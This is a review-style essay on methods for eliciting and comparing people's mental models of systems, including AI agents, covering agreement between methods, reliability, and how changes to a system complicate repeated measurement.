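Someone who has read an explanation of a music recommender could describe how the recommender works in an interview, draw a causal graph of it, or predict which songs it will play. If all three methods measure the person's mental model, their results should roughly agree. To check this, researchers have to use at least two methods on the same people, which many comparisons don't do. Tatlidil and colleagues had one group draw graphs and another answer questions about missing parts, so they could show which method gives higher scores on average, but not whether the same person would produce the same graph both ways.

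### Several methods, one group of people

In *Measuring mental models*, Rowe and Cooke (1995) tested whether four measures of what people know about a system predicted their performance. Three did, including ratings of how closely the system's components were related. Two of those three predicted performance independently, so each improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for the other.

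Suppose two measures each correlate at 0.5 with people's troubleshooting scores, so that either one alone accounts for 25% of the variation in those scores. What they account for together depends on r, the correlation between the two measures:

share explained by both = 0.5 ÷ (1 + r)

If r is 1, the second measure adds nothing and the share stays at 25%. The share rises to 33% if r is 0.5 and to 50% if r is 0.

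Two measures may predict performance independently because they pick up different parts of a mental model, or because they measure the same knowledge imperfectly and combining them cancels out some of the errors in each. Rowe and Cooke's result is therefore a good reason to use more than one measure, but it doesn't show how far the measures agree. The fourth measure may have accurately recorded beliefs that the task didn't call for.

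Rowe and colleagues (1996), in *Toward an Online Knowledge Assessment Methodology*, also found that three measures of students' knowledge predicted how well they traced faults in aircraft electronics. The two articles may draw on the same data, so the second may not be independent confirmation. Rowe and colleagues also applied Pathfinder, the method that turns relatedness ratings into networks, to the order of people's actions while troubleshooting, and the results distinguished high performers from low ones. Cook, Rowe and colleagues explain in *An Evaluative Comparison of Techniques for Measuring Student System Knowledge* that the wider aim was to help computer tutors diagnose what a student knows. A tutor that could do this from actions alone wouldn't have to stop to ask questions. However, good troubleshooters presumably score well because they take sensible actions, so a link between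 actions and performance is less surprising than one between ratings and performance.

Other studies that used two methods on the same people found less agreement. Rouse and Morris describe research in which operators of an industrial process explained what they would do in a situation and then did something different, possibly because they had described what they thought they should do. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment with a game-playing agent, the group that described the agent best sometimes predicted its next action worst. People's ratings of their own knowledge of AI were almost unrelated to their test scores.

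Some disagreement is inevitable, because a method that gives inconsistent results can't agree closely with anything else. If two methods measure exactly the same thing, with unrelated errors, the correlation to expect between them is:

expected correlation = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If two methods each have a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between their results is at most 0.5. The students' ratings in Politowicz and colleagues' autopilot study were often inconsistent, so a poor match between their networks and, say, their interviews would not have shown that the two methods measure different things. Anyone comparing methods should therefore use each one twice to estimate its reliability.

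Two methods can also differ because each brings out something the other misses. Sherlock and Rugg (2003), in *Using laddering and on-line self-report to elicit design rationale for software*, studied people's reasons for designing web pages as they did. They combined laddering, an interview technique that follows each answer with a further question such as "why?", with self-report, in which people described their thoughts during the task. The combination revealed issues that either technique alone would probably have missed. Design reasons aren't beliefs about how a device works, but the same could easily happen in a study of how people think a thermostat works.

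### How researchers choose a method

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. It records how each study defined and elicited mental models, and what type of model its method presupposed.

Some studies of mental models evaluated people's understanding of one specific system, as Kulesza and colleagues did with their music recommenders. Others looked for lay theories about a whole class of systems, such as chatbots. Researchers can score people's understanding of a single system against a reference model, but a whole class of systems seldom has one. If the two kinds of study reach different conclusions, the methods don't necessarily disagree, because people were answering questions about different things.

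The studies also went beyond the usual distinction between functional and structural models. Some treated people's models as analogies, and others as views of the AI as human-like. The kind of model affects which methods can agree. A user who thinks of an agent as a search engine can say so in an interview, but a causal graph with a fixed list of parts can't represent that analogy. A prediction test could detect the analogy only with a question chosen for that purpose.

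The type of system and the habits of a research community shaped the choice of method more than theory did, particularly in studies of predictive and explainable AI and of self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. This makes results hard to compare. For example, researchers might mostly give prediction tests to people who use loan software and mostly interview drivers. If drivers then seemed to think more about who is responsible and less about inputs and outputs, the difference could come from the cars or from the interviews. To find out which, researchers would have to use both methods with both groups.

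Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy offer nine guidelines meant to make the choice of method more deliberate and the results easier to compare. Even without the guidelines, their findings suggest that researchers should say whether they are studying one system or a class of systems, say what kind of mental model their method can detect, and justify the method by more than its use in earlier studies of the same technology.

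*Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents* (Cena and Grasso, 2025), a review limited to chatbots and voice assistants, starts from the more practical problem that these systems often frustrate people by not behaving as they expected. A researcher studying this problem needs to know which expectations fail and where they came from. A prediction test can answer the first question and an interview the second, so their results wouldn't have to agree.

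Sanchez and colleagues' proposal for a 2027 workshop sorts the methods into four families: talk led by the researcher, talk led by the participant, structured judgements such as prediction tests, and things people make, such as drawings and sorted cards. The organisers list as an open question whether results can be meaningfully compared even within a single study. They also plan an exercise in which pairs of attendees elicit each other's models of a coding agent or an image generator, choosing from several methods. If each pair repeated the exercise with a second method, the workshop would produce a small comparison between methods, which is currently missing.

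### Working backwards from behaviour

Rouse and Morris give a more basic reason why the methods may not agree. Each method of inferring a mental model from outside relies on evidence that could also be explained in other ways.

In one experiment, Kessel and Wickens trained some people to control a system by hand and others to monitor an automatic controller. When both groups then had to monitor, those who had practised by hand did better, even though they no longer had a control stick to feel. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the groups had developed different mental models, which relied on different information. This is plausible, but we learn little from it about the form of either model, and the result may partly reflect differences in how people perceived the display or made their responses.

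Researchers can also assume a mental model, calculate how well someone with that model would perform, and adjust it until the calculation matches a person's actual performance. Imagine a ship that turns at one degree a second and swings another 20 degrees after the person steering straightens the rudder. She straightens it 10 degrees before the heading she wants, so the ship overshoots by 10 degrees. A researcher could reproduce this overshoot by assuming she thinks the ship will swing only 10 degrees. But the overshoot would be the same if she knew the correct figure and took ten seconds to act. Rouse and Morris point out that a system has only one perfect model but infinitely many imperfect ones. A good match is enough to predict overshoots, but it doesn't establish what she believes.

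The researcher could ask her how far the ship will swing. That works when the answer is a number, but much of what skilled people know may be closer to a picture. Air traffic controllers in a study by Whitfield and Jackson had difficulty describing their "picture" of the traffic, and putting an image into words may distort it. Rouse and Morris also think that talking aloud reveals what people are thinking about but little about how they process it. They would use such reports mainly to suggest hypotheses for experiments.

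They argue that the better method depends on how much choice a task leaves people and how aware they are of reasoning with a model. If the task leaves little choice, as in steering along a fixed track, people have to adapt to the system to perform acceptably, so researchers can infer a good deal from what they do. If people are aware of reasoning with a model, as in solving a physics problem, asking them works better. The hardest cases are those in which people have a lot of choice and little awareness of how they decide, such as judging whether someone would make a good friend.

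Rouse and Morris observed in 1985 that automation was taking over the parts of a job that leave little choice, and this has become more relevant since. A person who hands a week's work to an AI agent can write the instructions in many ways, so the instructions are weak evidence of any particular belief about the agent. Petridis and colleagues were therefore right to interview people about their beliefs.

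Using several methods can make up for some of these weaknesses, but Rouse and Morris considered it very unlikely that anyone could capture a whole mental model, partly because they thought a mental model probably doesn't have a single, fixed form.

### Stored models and models built on the spot

Tatlidil and colleagues suggest that people may build their representation of an object when they are asked about it. Rouse and Morris's definition of a mental model covers this possibility because it doesn't distinguish between knowledge people retrieve and knowledge they work out. But a stored model should produce different evidence from one built on the spot.

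If people have a stored model, their particular mistakes should turn up whichever method a researcher uses. Suppose 100 people draw a desk fan, and 40 of them draw an arrow from the stand to the crank because they wrongly believe the crank can't turn without the stand. A month later, all 100 draw the fan again, and 32 of the 40 repeat the mistake. On another day, the researcher asks everyone whether the crank would still turn if the stand were gone, and 40 people say no. If the two answers were unrelated, about 16 of these 40 people (40%) would also have drawn the false arrow the first time. A number near 16 would therefore mean that people tend to make this mistake afresh, in response to something about each task. If the number were near 32, changing the method would matter no more than the passage of time, as we would expect if people have a stored model.

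Overall scores can't show whether a person makes the same mistakes under two methods. Both methods could rank people in the same order because some people know more about machines, even if each person made different mistakes under each method.

If people answer from a stored model, their answers should also stay the same regardless of which questions came earlier. In Gentner and Tenney's thermostat survey, the answers varied with what the researchers had asked first, which is some evidence against storage.

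Stable answers are limited evidence that people store a mental model. In Tullio and colleagues' study, staff accounts of the door display hardly changed, but the staff could have rebuilt the same account each time from the same background knowledge. Response times are also inconclusive. Kieras found that some people paused for longer when they had more to work out, but people with a stored model would also need time to run it.

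Mental models are probably partly remembered and partly made up on the spot. Bill, the valve theorist in Kempton's study, soon forgot the theory he had made up during an interview, but his comparison of the thermostat to a gas pedal seems to have been more stable. People may keep such comparisons and scattered facts for years, and assemble them into an explanation only when they need one.

If so, it is more useful to ask which method resembles the situation the researcher cares about than which one reveals the real model. Three of Sarter and Woods's pilots remembered to disconnect the autothrottle only when a researcher mentioned it. They would probably have scored full marks on a questionnaire that named the step. But nobody mentions it during a real aborted takeoff, so their first answer is the better guide to what they would do.

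### When the system changes between two measurements

People's models also change as they use a system. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, criticise research on AI in organisations for generally treating the human decision-maker as fixed. Researchers could track these changes by measuring people's models more than once, but the software may also change between measurements.

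In the workshop proposal's example, a user believes that a coding agent can't read files listed in .gitignore. If a researcher asks about this belief in January and again in March, the agent's developer may have released an update in between.

| Can the agent read the files? | What the user believes | Score in January | Score in March | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, then no | it can't, both times | wrong | right | learned nothing |
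| no, then yes | it can't, both times | right | wrong | forgot nothing |
| yes, both times | it can't, then it can | wrong | right | corrected a mistake |
| no, then yes | it can't, then it can | right | right | kept up with the update |

The first and third users have identical scores, but only the third has learned anything. The second user's score falls although their belief stays the same, and this user is the most likely to send private data to an outside company. The fourth user's scores stay the same even though both the agent and the user's belief changed.

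To tell these users apart, the researcher has to keep their answers as well as their scores, and check on both dates whether the agent can read a harmless listed file. With a longer list of questions, it also helps to score the March answers against both versions of the agent. Beliefs that fit only the January version are out of date, while beliefs that fit neither were probably never true. Outdated answer keys are especially risky with questionnaires, because nothing on the form shows that a "correct" option is no longer correct. A prediction test avoids this problem as long as the researcher runs the current version of the agent.

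Keeping everyone on the January version would make learning easier to measure, but then the researcher could not tell whether people notice updates, which may matter most for an agent with access to their files. The January question can also prompt people to check what the agent can read, so the researcher should include a separate group questioned only in March.

Systems that adapt to their users complicate the scoring further. If what an agent can read depends on the permissions each person has granted, two people can give opposite answers to the same question and both be right. The researcher then needs a reference model for each person's copy of the agent and has to check it on the day of the interview.
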